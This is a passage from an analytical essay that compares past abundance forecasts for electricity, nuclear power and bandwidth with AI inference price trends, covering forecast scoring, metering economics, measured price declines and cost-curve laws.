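# How accurate past forecasts of technological abundance were, and what they imply for the cost of AI

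## What an abundance forecast claims and how to score it

An abundance forecast is a prediction that a good will become so cheap and plentiful that its cost stops limiting its use. Technologists have made such forecasts for a century, often in nearly the same words. In the 1920s the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz expected electricity to become so cheap that it would not be worth metering. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter" (Terzic, 2018, *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*). In the 1990s the writer George Gilder and others expected bandwidth, the carrying capacity of communication lines, to become almost free. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, now applies Strauss's phrase to AI (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*).

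Steve Steinberg complained in Wired in 1995 that pundits were predicting for bandwidth what experts had once predicted for nuclear power, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. Altman himself has said that the old energy-industry phrase "didn't quite work", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*.

### Technologies of different kinds

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these criteria in 1995, and electricity and computing meet all three. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as historical examples.

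The historical cases are electricity, nuclear power, bandwidth and computing. Nuclear power is only one source of electricity, and a kilowatt-hour from a reactor runs the same motor as one from a coal plant. Bandwidth is likewise one part of computing and the internet. Counting how many forecasts came true would therefore mix whole technologies with their parts.

The difference matters for scoring because reactors can turn out expensive while electricity as a whole gets cheaper. A component can also become nearly free without the user noticing, because the user still pays for everything around it. Steinberg made this objection in 1995, pointing out that a phone caller pays for fast transmission as well as bandwidth. General-purpose technologies are a further complication because people keep finding new uses for them as they improve, and those uses cost money.

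### Cost, price and bill

Forecasters tend to conflate four quantities that can change separately. Unit cost is what it costs to produce one unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a transmitted bit. The price to the user is what the seller charges for that unit. It normally also covers delivery, overheads and profit, though a seller trying to gain market share may temporarily charge less than cost. The quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance, rather than of whatever is currently on sale. The bill is a user's total spending, which is price times quantity.

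A hypothetical importer buys machine translation by the page. In the first year, it translates only its contracts. By the second year, the provider offers a better service at half the price, and the importer also starts translating its emails and customer reviews.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost (provider's cost per page, best service) | 6 cents | 3 cents |
| Price to the user (per page, best service) | 10 cents | 5 cents |
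| Quality-adjusted price (per page, at the year 1 standard) | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| Pages per month | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Monthly bill | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Unit cost and price have halved, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 90%, and the importer's bill has tripled. The importer is no worse off, because it could now translate only its contracts at last year's quality for $100 a month, but it chose to buy more. A rising bill alone therefore doesn't refute an abundance forecast. The forecast was that cost would stop limiting use, so stronger evidence against it would be an importer that leaves useful pages untranslated because of their cost.

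After training a model, a developer runs it for customers, a step called inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Sellers measure use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and charge separately for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model generates). Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a frontier model of late 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The previous version cost $10 and $50.

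Much of the output never reaches the customer's screen. Many models generate long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills these "reasoning tokens" as output, according to its *Understanding and counting tokens*. Suppose a customer sends Fable 5.2 a 3,000-word contract and gets back a 300-word summary. The contract costs about 3 cents and the summary under 2 cents. If the model also generated 5,000 reasoning tokens, and the seller bills them as output, they would add 20 cents. This is why OpenAI warns customers that a lower price per token does not necessarily mean a lower total cost.

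In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI announced an 80% price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, and argued that customers should look at the cost of a successful outcome, counting retries, errors and human oversight. This measure is close to a quality-adjusted price and arguably better than a token price for judging whether AI is getting cheaper, but it is much harder for an outsider to observe. Bills are easier to see, and some have risen quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs* quotes Altman on customers who complain that they spent their whole 2026 AI budget in the first quarter.

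### What "too cheap to meter" means

Read literally, "too cheap to meter" describes how a seller charges, without specifying how much. Terzic points out that Strauss never promised free electricity, only electricity that nobody would need to meter. Meters cost money to install, read and maintain, but they discourage customers from using units that cost more to supply than they are worth to them. A seller has reason to drop the meter when it costs more than it saves.

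Economists have an exact version of this for society as a whole, which Ornaghi and Tonin (2019) apply to household water in *The effects of the universal metering programme on water consumption*. Let *c* be the cost of supplying one more unit and *m* the yearly cost of a meter. Without a meter, extra water is free to the household, so it keeps using water until more would be of no use. With a meter that charges *c* per unit, it cuts its yearly use by *D*. The supplier saves *c* × *D*, and the household loses the value of the water it no longer uses. That value ranges from *c* per unit down to nothing, and averages half of *c* if demand follows a straight line. The net gain is ½ × *c* × *D*, and the meter is worth having only if this exceeds *m*.

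The phrase has some merit, because falling costs can make meters pointless fairly fast. If *c* halves, the cutback *D* halves too, so the gain from metering falls to a quarter of what it was. But *c* is only the cost of one more unit. The seller must still pay for the reservoir, the reactor and the network, and can recover that money through a flat charge of any size.

City water shows that an unmetered service can still carry a large flat charge. New York did not meter its retail water in the 1950s, which Terzic suggests Strauss, a New Yorker, would have known. The city started a universal metering program in 1988, but some apartment buildings still pay a flat rate. Paige (2024), in *New York City's Water And Sewer System*, a study for the city's Independent Budget Office, found that in 2020 buildings on the main flat-rate plan owed $1,052.29 per apartment for water and sewer service, however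 much the residents used. Among metered apartment buildings, 82% paid less than this per apartment. Some landlords on the flat rate would presumably save money with a meter, and Paige suggests that they may be paying extra for a predictable bill.

Terzic runs a similar calculation for nuclear power. He assumes that fuel and other variable costs made up 4 to 5% of the cost of generating nuclear electricity, and that generation made up about 40% of a household's bill. Variable costs would then be about 2% of the bill, roughly what he assumes metering cost. On those numbers, a utility could have scrapped its meters and broken even, while customers kept paying nearly as much as before. But the argument leaves out that households that pay nothing extra for extra use will use more at peak times, so the utility will have to build more plants. Evidence from water metering suggests the effect would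 not be small. Ornaghi and Tonin found that consumption dropped by 22% when Southern Water put meters into homes across south-east England from 2010. Resources' *Metered water use* reports an estimated drop of at least 28% among customers who got meters in Philadelphia between 1955 and 1960.

Whether a seller meters a good depends on the cost of metering as well as the price of the good. Terzic quotes a 1917 complaint that meters and the bookkeeping behind them made it prohibitively expensive to serve small electricity customers. A utility might therefore drop the meter for those customers even if its electricity was expensive. Counting AI tokens, by contrast, costs almost nothing, because the seller's software produces the count with every request. Metering can therefore be worthwhile even when inference costs very little, so the fact that AI is metered doesn't show that it is expensive.

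In practice, AI companies have been adding metered charges. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes how Anthropic moved its plan for large companies to $20 per user per month plus a charge for tokens, and how OpenAI switched its coding tool Codex from charging per message to charging by tokens in April 2026. In the talk where he borrowed Strauss's phrase, Altman also said people would buy intelligence "on a meter", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reported.

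Meters may remain for reasons besides cost. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, Altman said OpenAI had planned to replace token charges with a single price per task, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even when it cost more, because they distrusted a price they could not inspect. Some of OpenAI's largest customers reportedly do pay only for completed jobs, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. The wish for certainty can therefore lead customers to keep a meter, or to pay to avoid one, as New York landlords do. The size of the bill and the amount of rationing are better tests of abundance than whether a meter exists.

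### Scoring a forecast

Four questions cover most of what one would want to know about an abundance forecast after the fact:

1. Was the direction right?
2. Was the rate right?
3. Was the date right?
4. Did the predicted consequence for users follow?

A forecast deserves only a little credit for getting the direction right, because it can still be far off on the rate. Suppose someone predicts that a cost will halve every year, and it actually falls by 20% a year. After ten years, the predicted cost is about a thousandth of the starting cost and the actual cost is about a tenth, so the forecast is too low by a factor of more than 100.

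Scoring a forecast's date requires some tolerance. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a rule that allows an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so an event forecast for 20 years ahead can arrive between year 14 and year 26. Under that rule, about 38% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

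Abundance forecasts are harder to get right than most technology forecasts because they also predict the consequence for users. Kott and Perconti, who work at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten experts grade them, with partial credit for predictions that were partly right. They rated overall accuracy as quite high. But a prediction earned full marks if the system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. An abundance forecast also requires the technology to become cheap, and to be cheap for the end user, so success rates from studies like this one probably overstate how accurate abundance forecasts are. Partial credit is still worth keeping, because a forecast that gets the cost curve right and the consequence wrong is useful.

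A forecast can't be scored if it is too vague to fail. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contrasts two old predictions. Anyone can check the 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But to check the 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, someone must first decide what counts as reliable. Researchers usually exclude such statements, as Kott and Perconti did, so forecasters are not marked down for vague predictions. "Too cheap to meter" is also vague, since it gives no price and no firm date. OpenAI's definition of abundance as intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable has the same problem, because a small improvement every year would always satisfy it.

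The choice of examples can also mislead. Muehlhauser observes that writers on long-range forecasting list a few prescient predictions if they think it works and a few embarrassing ones if they think it doesn't. Strauss's line is famous largely because it failed, so people who quote it against AI are using an example already selected for failure.

Grading a whole list of forecasts gives a fairer picture of accuracy than grading only well-known ones. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technologies they thought very likely by 2000, and a panel of eight experts later graded all of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the panel judged about 45% accurate. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95%, though their wording is somewhat ambiguous. Among the worst forecasts were human hibernation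 and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Among the best was "inexpensive high-capacity" communication around the world, which was effectively an abundance forecast. Kahn and Wiener were right about 80% of the time on computers and communications, as Kott and Perconti note, but less than half the time in every other field. Electricity, nuclear power, bandwidth and computing are all well-known cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often abundance forecasts come true, but they can show where each forecast failed or proved correct.

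## The case that AI will become too cheap to meter

Optimists about the cost of AI rely mainly on measured price declines. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold a year since at least 2023, and optimists expect most of the causes to continue. Sam Altman has made the best-known forecasts, a few of which are specific enough to check.

### Altman's forecasts

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero once sufficiently powerful AI joined the workforce, which would make goods and services cheaper. He also expected smart machines to help build smarter ones, which would speed up progress.

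In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he described as a doubling every 18 months. Over five years, Altman's rate would reduce the cost by a factor of 100,000, compared with about a tenfold improvement under Moore's law.

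Altman's example doesn't fit the published prices. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5, a sixfold fall. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.15. Du's data include a better example for his argument. By February 2025, Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), for $0.10. That is a 300-fold fall in 23 months, or about 20-fold a year.

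Four months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that as the production of data centers becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 30,000 queries. The forecast has no date and depends on robots that can build other robots, chip factories and data centers, yet the same essay describes intelligence too cheap to meter as "well within grasp".

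In July 2025 Altman went further, telling a Federal Reserve conference that it looked as if "we're about to deliver" on the phrase. Lichtenberg reported him as saying that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years, which implies a fall of more than 100,000-fold since 2020. Du's longest comparison, from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, shows a 600-fold fall in the price per token. The rest would have to come from better quality, which is hard to measure over that period because GPT-3 couldn't do much of what people now use AI for.

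In March 2026 he talked about selling intelligence "on a meter", Gizmodo reported. This seems to conflict with his July remark, but the two are compatible if the metered price is tiny. Also in March, he talked about society having to learn to manage "abundance" after millennia of managing scarcity, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman's views on supply are harder to reconcile with the forecast. At Stanford in June 2026, he said that computing power would in some sense stay scarce for as long as AI kept improving, because demand would outgrow new hardware, according to 李's Chinese report of the interview, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. Buyers bid the price of a scarce good above the cost of making it, so a lasting shortage would keep the price of AI above the cost of electricity, even if efficiency improved as fast as Altman expects.

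Altman made his most checkable forecast in October 2026. OpenAI had spent about $10 million on computing for a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In an interview summarized by Huxiu, Altman bet that within a year of that proof, OpenAI could prove the same result again for a hundredth of the cost, using smarter models and better-organized teams of AI agents. More generally, he expects efficiency to improve tenfold each year. Unlike "too cheap to meter," the bet has a specific cost and deadline. But a fair test would have to keep the first proof out of the new model's training data.

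### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI has been falling. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from Internet Archive snapshots of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, dated April 2024 to November 2025. The research group Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions; a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering. They multiplied these token counts by the prices to get the cost of running each benchmark. This cost includes the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, which token prices alone don't reflect.

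They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time in years. The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than a rise from 50% to 55%. β₂ measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. Their main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared about those two things wouldn't choose it.

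| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The ranges in parentheses are 90% confidence intervals. Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall at five- to tenfold a year, a little below Altman's tenfold. The software result is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

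The two right-hand columns are meant to isolate the effect of better algorithms from other causes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition between hosts should push its price close to its cost. Hardware costs for a given performance fall by about 30% a year. With that effect removed, open-weight prices still fall about threefold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better training data. On a logarithmic scale, this progress would account for about three quarters of the fall in open-weight prices.

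The threefold figure depends on dropping the uncompetitive models. With every open-weight model included, the estimate for GPQA-Diamond is 0.85, which would mean algorithms got slightly worse, though the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues think the developers of the dropped models were often pursuing other goals, such as speed. That seems plausible, but excluding those models means the threefold figure describes the best value on the market rather than the typical model.

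They also found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes 100 times as much of it, the cost of the best result rises tenfold. Altman wrote in a February 2025 essay that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would produce this pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held cost fixed. These findings are compatible with the forecast, which concerns the cost of a given level of AI, and this year's best performance should be cheap before long. The forecast is less reassuring for users who always need the best model.

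A 2025 Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier and colleagues had found much faster and less even declines, from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the task and the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower numbers to counting the tokens each test used, leaving out the unusually rapid period before April 2024, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark. But they too found that the rate varied widely with performance. The price of the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. One possible reason for the gap is that performance only one or two companies can offer starts out expensive, so its price has further to fall. A forecast of the price of AI therefore needs to specify the level of performance.

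Du's estimates look much less favorable. He sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and found that input prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. Those are yearly falls of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. Prices in the flagship tier showed almost no trend. However, Du's tiers don't hold quality fixed, and a model in the cheapest tier in 2026 is far better than one from 2023. He also defined a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so flagship prices can't fall below $5. The half-lives show how list prices have changed, but they are weak evidence about the price of a given capability.

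Prices fell sharply again in 2026. Between June and September, OpenAI cut the price of its cheap Luna model from $1 to $0.10 per million input tokens, releasing a new version along the way, and the price of its larger Sol model from $5 to $2 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). On September 3, it also introduced a more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10. But 26 days later it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to Astra, at a fifth of the price.

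Some large price cuts don't appear in the headline prices. An AI agent writing code rereads the whole conversation at each step, and sellers charge a lower "cache" rate for text the model has already processed. Anthropic cut this rate by 75% for Fable 5.1 and left its other prices alone. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use, because cache reads make up 96 to 99% of what coding agents consume. If that is a share of tokens rather than dollars, his estimate is too high, since an output token cost 50 times as much as a cached one, but the saving would still be substantial.

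The average price customers paid fell more slowly than the prices that were cut most. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many AI models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April 2026 level by the autumn. At that pace, prices would fall roughly fivefold in a year. Total spending rose between April and the autumn.

### Why inference gets cheaper

To generate a token, a chip reads a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and does arithmetic with them. The cost depends mostly on how many parameters the chip uses, how much memory each one takes, how many customers the chip serves at once, and the price of the chip and its electricity. The seller then adds a margin. All of these have been changing in ways that lower the price of a token.

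Better chips are the most familiar cause of falling AI costs. If they cut costs by 30% a year, chips alone would make AI ten times cheaper in about six and a half years. These reductions can continue for as long as manufacturers keep producing better chips.

Smaller models that match older, larger ones have probably mattered more. Developers train a small model on better data, or on the output of a large model, until it performs as well as last year's large one. This has happened repeatedly, and nobody knows how small a model of a given ability can get. "Mixture-of-experts" designs also reduce computation, by using only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and Du calculates that this cuts the computation per token 18-fold. That reduction is largely one-off, because a second 18-fold cut would require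 the model to run on about 0.3% of its parameters.

Lower-precision arithmetic has a clearer limit. Developers used to store each parameter in 16 bits, and many now use 8 or 4. Each halving also halves the data the chip has to read. But only two more halvings would take a parameter from 4 bits to 1, and quality usually suffers well before that.

Batching means serving many customers at once, so that reading the model's parameters once produces a token for each of them. The savings are large at first but level off once the chip's arithmetic units are fully used. After that, better scheduling can only reduce idle time. Sellers with few customers save less, which gives large providers an advantage.

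Other software improvements are smaller but frequent, and jyn (2026) collects several in *tokens too cheap to meter*. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, became about 40% more energy-efficient in 15 months. Intel reported that software changes alone multiplied its throughput on one industry benchmark by 2.4. Each change can be made only once, but programmers may keep finding new ones for years.

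Competition lowers prices by reducing sellers' profit margins rather than their costs. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o. Something similar seems to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have cost more than DeepSeek V4 Pro for the same quality. But once a seller has given up its profit margin, its prices can't fall faster than its costs for long, and they could rise again if some competitors left the market.

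This makes it doubtful that the recent rate of decline will last. Better chips and smaller models will probably keep lowering costs for a while. Lower numerical precision, batching and shrinking margins contributed to the measured fall but can't go much further. The optimists' case depends heavily on how much of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms came from repeatable rather than one-off improvements, which the available data don't show.

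### Why AI might differ from earlier technologies

Optimists can fairly respond to the comparison with nuclear power that AI can get cheaper without new construction. A better way of running a model can reach every suitable chip within days, while a better reactor design helps only after someone builds the reactor, which can take a decade. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that about three quarters of the fall in open-weight prices came from algorithms, most of the decline so far needed no new construction. The argument is weaker for Altman's idea that costs will approach the price of electricity, because that requires building much cheaper chips and data centers.

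The second argument is that AI will speed up its own improvement. In June 2025, Altman called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement." OpenAI has since asked GPT-5.6 to make itself cheaper to run. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the model's improvements to low-level chip code cut serving costs by 20%. The model also made token generation over 15% more efficient by improving speculative decoding, a technique that quickly drafts several tokens and then checks them in one step. Willison (2026) reports that it also found ways to keep chips from sitting idle.

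These gains are real but modest compared with the forecast. If the two savings multiply, they reduce costs by about 30%, and OpenAI would need six or seven such rounds every year to reach Altman's tenfold rate. The two savings also explain only a small part of Luna's 80% price cut, which OpenAI announced at the same time. The rest must have come from other efficiency gains or a lower profit margin. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency at every layer. But OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range Terra by only 20% that day and left Sol's unchanged, which suggests that competition at the cheap end of the market also contributed.

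Other evidence from late 2026 is better for the optimists. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, took less computing to serve than Opus 5 and was priced lower for that reason. Woolf estimates the total saving at 40 to 60% in two months, for a better model. OpenAI claims that Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts*. That would be a 17-fold fall in a year, somewhat faster than Altman's rate, although OpenAI selected the benchmarks used in the comparison.

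Du's index of the best quality available for the price, however, improved about fourfold during 2024 and then barely moved until the end of 2025. The index may not reflect progress in the models that people use for demanding work, because only two of the 318 models in his March 2026 data define the frontier, and both cost one cent per million tokens. A stall in more capable models would be a serious warning, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues, which run to November 2025, are probably a better guide to their progress.

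jyn, a programmer who presents perhaps the most thorough popular version of the optimistic case, expects tokens to be as cheap as electricity within the decade, and models of today's frontier quality to run on ordinary hardware in three to six years. jyn also claims that prices fall by several orders of magnitude a year, which is more than the data support. The main evidence is a comparison of two charts that shows the cost per task falling about a hundredfold between 2025 and 2026. That is two orders of magnitude, in a single year.

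### Objections to the measurements

Critics can object that benchmark scores overstate how useful a cheap model is. A developer can train a small model to do well on tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. If so, the price of useful work has fallen less than the price of a given test score. Woolf's account contains some evidence for this. Opus 5 beat the much larger Fable 5 on some benchmarks, but users' reports were more mixed. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as its predecessor but was a disappointment, so OpenAI replaced it within a week.

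The reply is that this problem affects the estimated rate of the price decline more than its direction. If a cheap new model is really only as good as an older model that scored somewhat lower, the buyer still gets that lower level of performance for much less than it used to cost. The error would also have to grow every year to produce a steady false decline. It might well do so if developers are getting better at training for tests, and measuring what it costs to finish real jobs would settle the matter. The weakest of the three results in *The Price of Progress* is for software engineering, which is the closest to paid work.

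List prices also differ from costs. In Du's clearest example, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 in early 2025, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a rival, R1. He concludes that OpenAI's premium reflected market power rather than the cost of reasoning. If so, part of the fall in AI prices came from shrinking profits. Gundlach and colleagues estimated open-weight models separately to account for this, and comparing the columns in the table gives a rough idea of how large that part is. Prices for all models fell only about 1.2 times as fast as open-weight prices on the science questions, but 2.5 times as fast on mathematics. A forecaster should extrapolate only the part of the decline that comes from falling costs.

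The most common suspicion is that investors are subsidizing the price of AI. According to 赵's Chinese news report *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"，Altman公开承认行业烧钱危机*, AI companies charged less than their running costs for most of the boom to win customers. The report puts OpenAI's spending at about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue and attributes the loss mainly to inference. The figure is second-hand, and if some of the money went to training and research, the loss on inference would be smaller.

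Even if we take this subsidy at face value, it can't explain much of the decline. If OpenAI had to raise its prices by 35% to break even, a fivefold yearly fall in costs would cancel the increase in a little over two months. A constant subsidy doesn't affect the rate of decline, because it lowers the first and last prices by the same proportion. If subsidies alone produced a fivefold yearly fall for two years, a seller that began by charging its full cost would end up charging 4% of it. Some temporary discounts have also lasted. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a promotional price in June 2026 and made that price permanent in August.

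Subsidies could still matter a great deal to some customers. A company that loses an average of 35 cents on the dollar could make a healthy profit on light users and very large losses on heavy ones, especially if it sells flat-rate subscriptions. If investors lost patience, heavy users might face steep price increases even while the cost of serving them continued to fall.

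## The case for extrapolating cost trends with error bars

Altman and other optimists extrapolate a few years of falling AI prices far into the future. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have spent more than a decade testing how well such extrapolation works for other technologies. They conclude that the costs of many technologies fall regularly enough to forecast, each at its own rate, provided the forecaster also states the uncertainty. For a technology as young as AI, that uncertainty is very large.

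### Two laws of falling cost

The generalized Moore's law is the rule that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

*p* = *p*₀ × e^(−*μt*)

If the unit cost of a technology starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady yearly rate *μ*, its cost after *t* years is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*μt*), where e is about 2.718. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate *μ* at 0.121 for solar modules over 41 years, or a fall in cost of about 11% a year. At that rate, a module that costs $1.00 per watt today would cost $1.00 × e^(−1.21), or about 30 cents per watt, in ten years.

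Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of building airplanes and proposed that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

*p* = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), *B* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to production. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). For solar modules *w* is 0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%. Cumulative production of modules grew by about 37% a year, which compounds to a 24-fold increase in ten years. The $1.00 module would then cost $1.00 × 24^(−0.38), or 30 cents.

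The two answers agree for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production *x* grows at a steady rate *r*, it is proportional to e^(*rt*). Under Wright's law, cost then falls at the rate *wr* each year, which is the generalized Moore's law with *μ* = *wr*. For solar modules, *w* is 0.38 and *r* is 0.318, so *wr* is 0.121.

The laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If cumulative production of solar modules only doubled over the next ten years, the $1.00 module would cost 77 cents under Wright's law but still 30 cents under the generalized Moore's law. Such cases are rare in the data, partly because cumulative production smooths out good and bad years. For Japanese beer, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 9 percentage points for production but less than 2 for cumulative production.

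Rates of decline vary widely. The table converts some of the estimates by Lafond and colleagues into percentages. Volatility, written *K*, measures how erratic the decline was. It is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of cost.

| Technology | Years of data | Cost fall per year | Cost fall per doubling of cumulative production | Volatility (*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 44% | 0.24 |
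| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 36% | 38% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 41 | 11% | 23% | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 4% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Beer | 17 | 4% | 15% | 0.04 |
| Primary aluminum | 39 | 2% | 13% | 0.08 |

### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected inflation-adjusted costs and production figures for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. To compare six proposed laws, they picked a past year for each technology, fitted each law to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They repeated this test, called a hindcast, from every possible starting year.

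| Law | What determines cost | How it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Much like Wright |
| Moore, generalized | Time | Close behind Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worst at long range |
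| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Left out of the final ranking because of large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is typical of a formula with too many parameters for a short record. The other five laws performed so similarly that choosing among them hardly mattered. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. On the fitted error curve, a typical forecast missed by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty.

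The hindcasts gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The generalized Moore's law predicts costs from time alone, so its near tie with Wright's law is impressive. Lafond and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on 51 technologies, again treating future production as known, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

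### How forecast errors grow

A fitted trend line treats an unusually expensive year as a temporary departure, after which the cost returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat such shocks as permanent. In their model the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log *p*(*t*) = log *p*(*t* − 1) − *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *n*(*t*) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the cost can move far from the original trend.

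To forecast the cost *τ* years ahead, they average the yearly changes over the past *m* years and extend that average from today's cost. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks will arrive. Each adds *K*² to the variance of the error (its average squared size), so *τ* years of shocks add *K*²*τ*. The estimated rate will also be somewhat wrong, because an average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Applying a wrong rate for *τ* years multiplies that variance by *τ*². Adding these together gives

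variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Once the horizon is longer than the record, not knowing the true rate does more damage than future shocks.

The full formula has two corrections. Forecasters have to estimate *K* from the same *m* changes, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). Shocks are also autocorrelated, meaning that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Farmer and Lafond use *θ* for the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's change. With both corrections,

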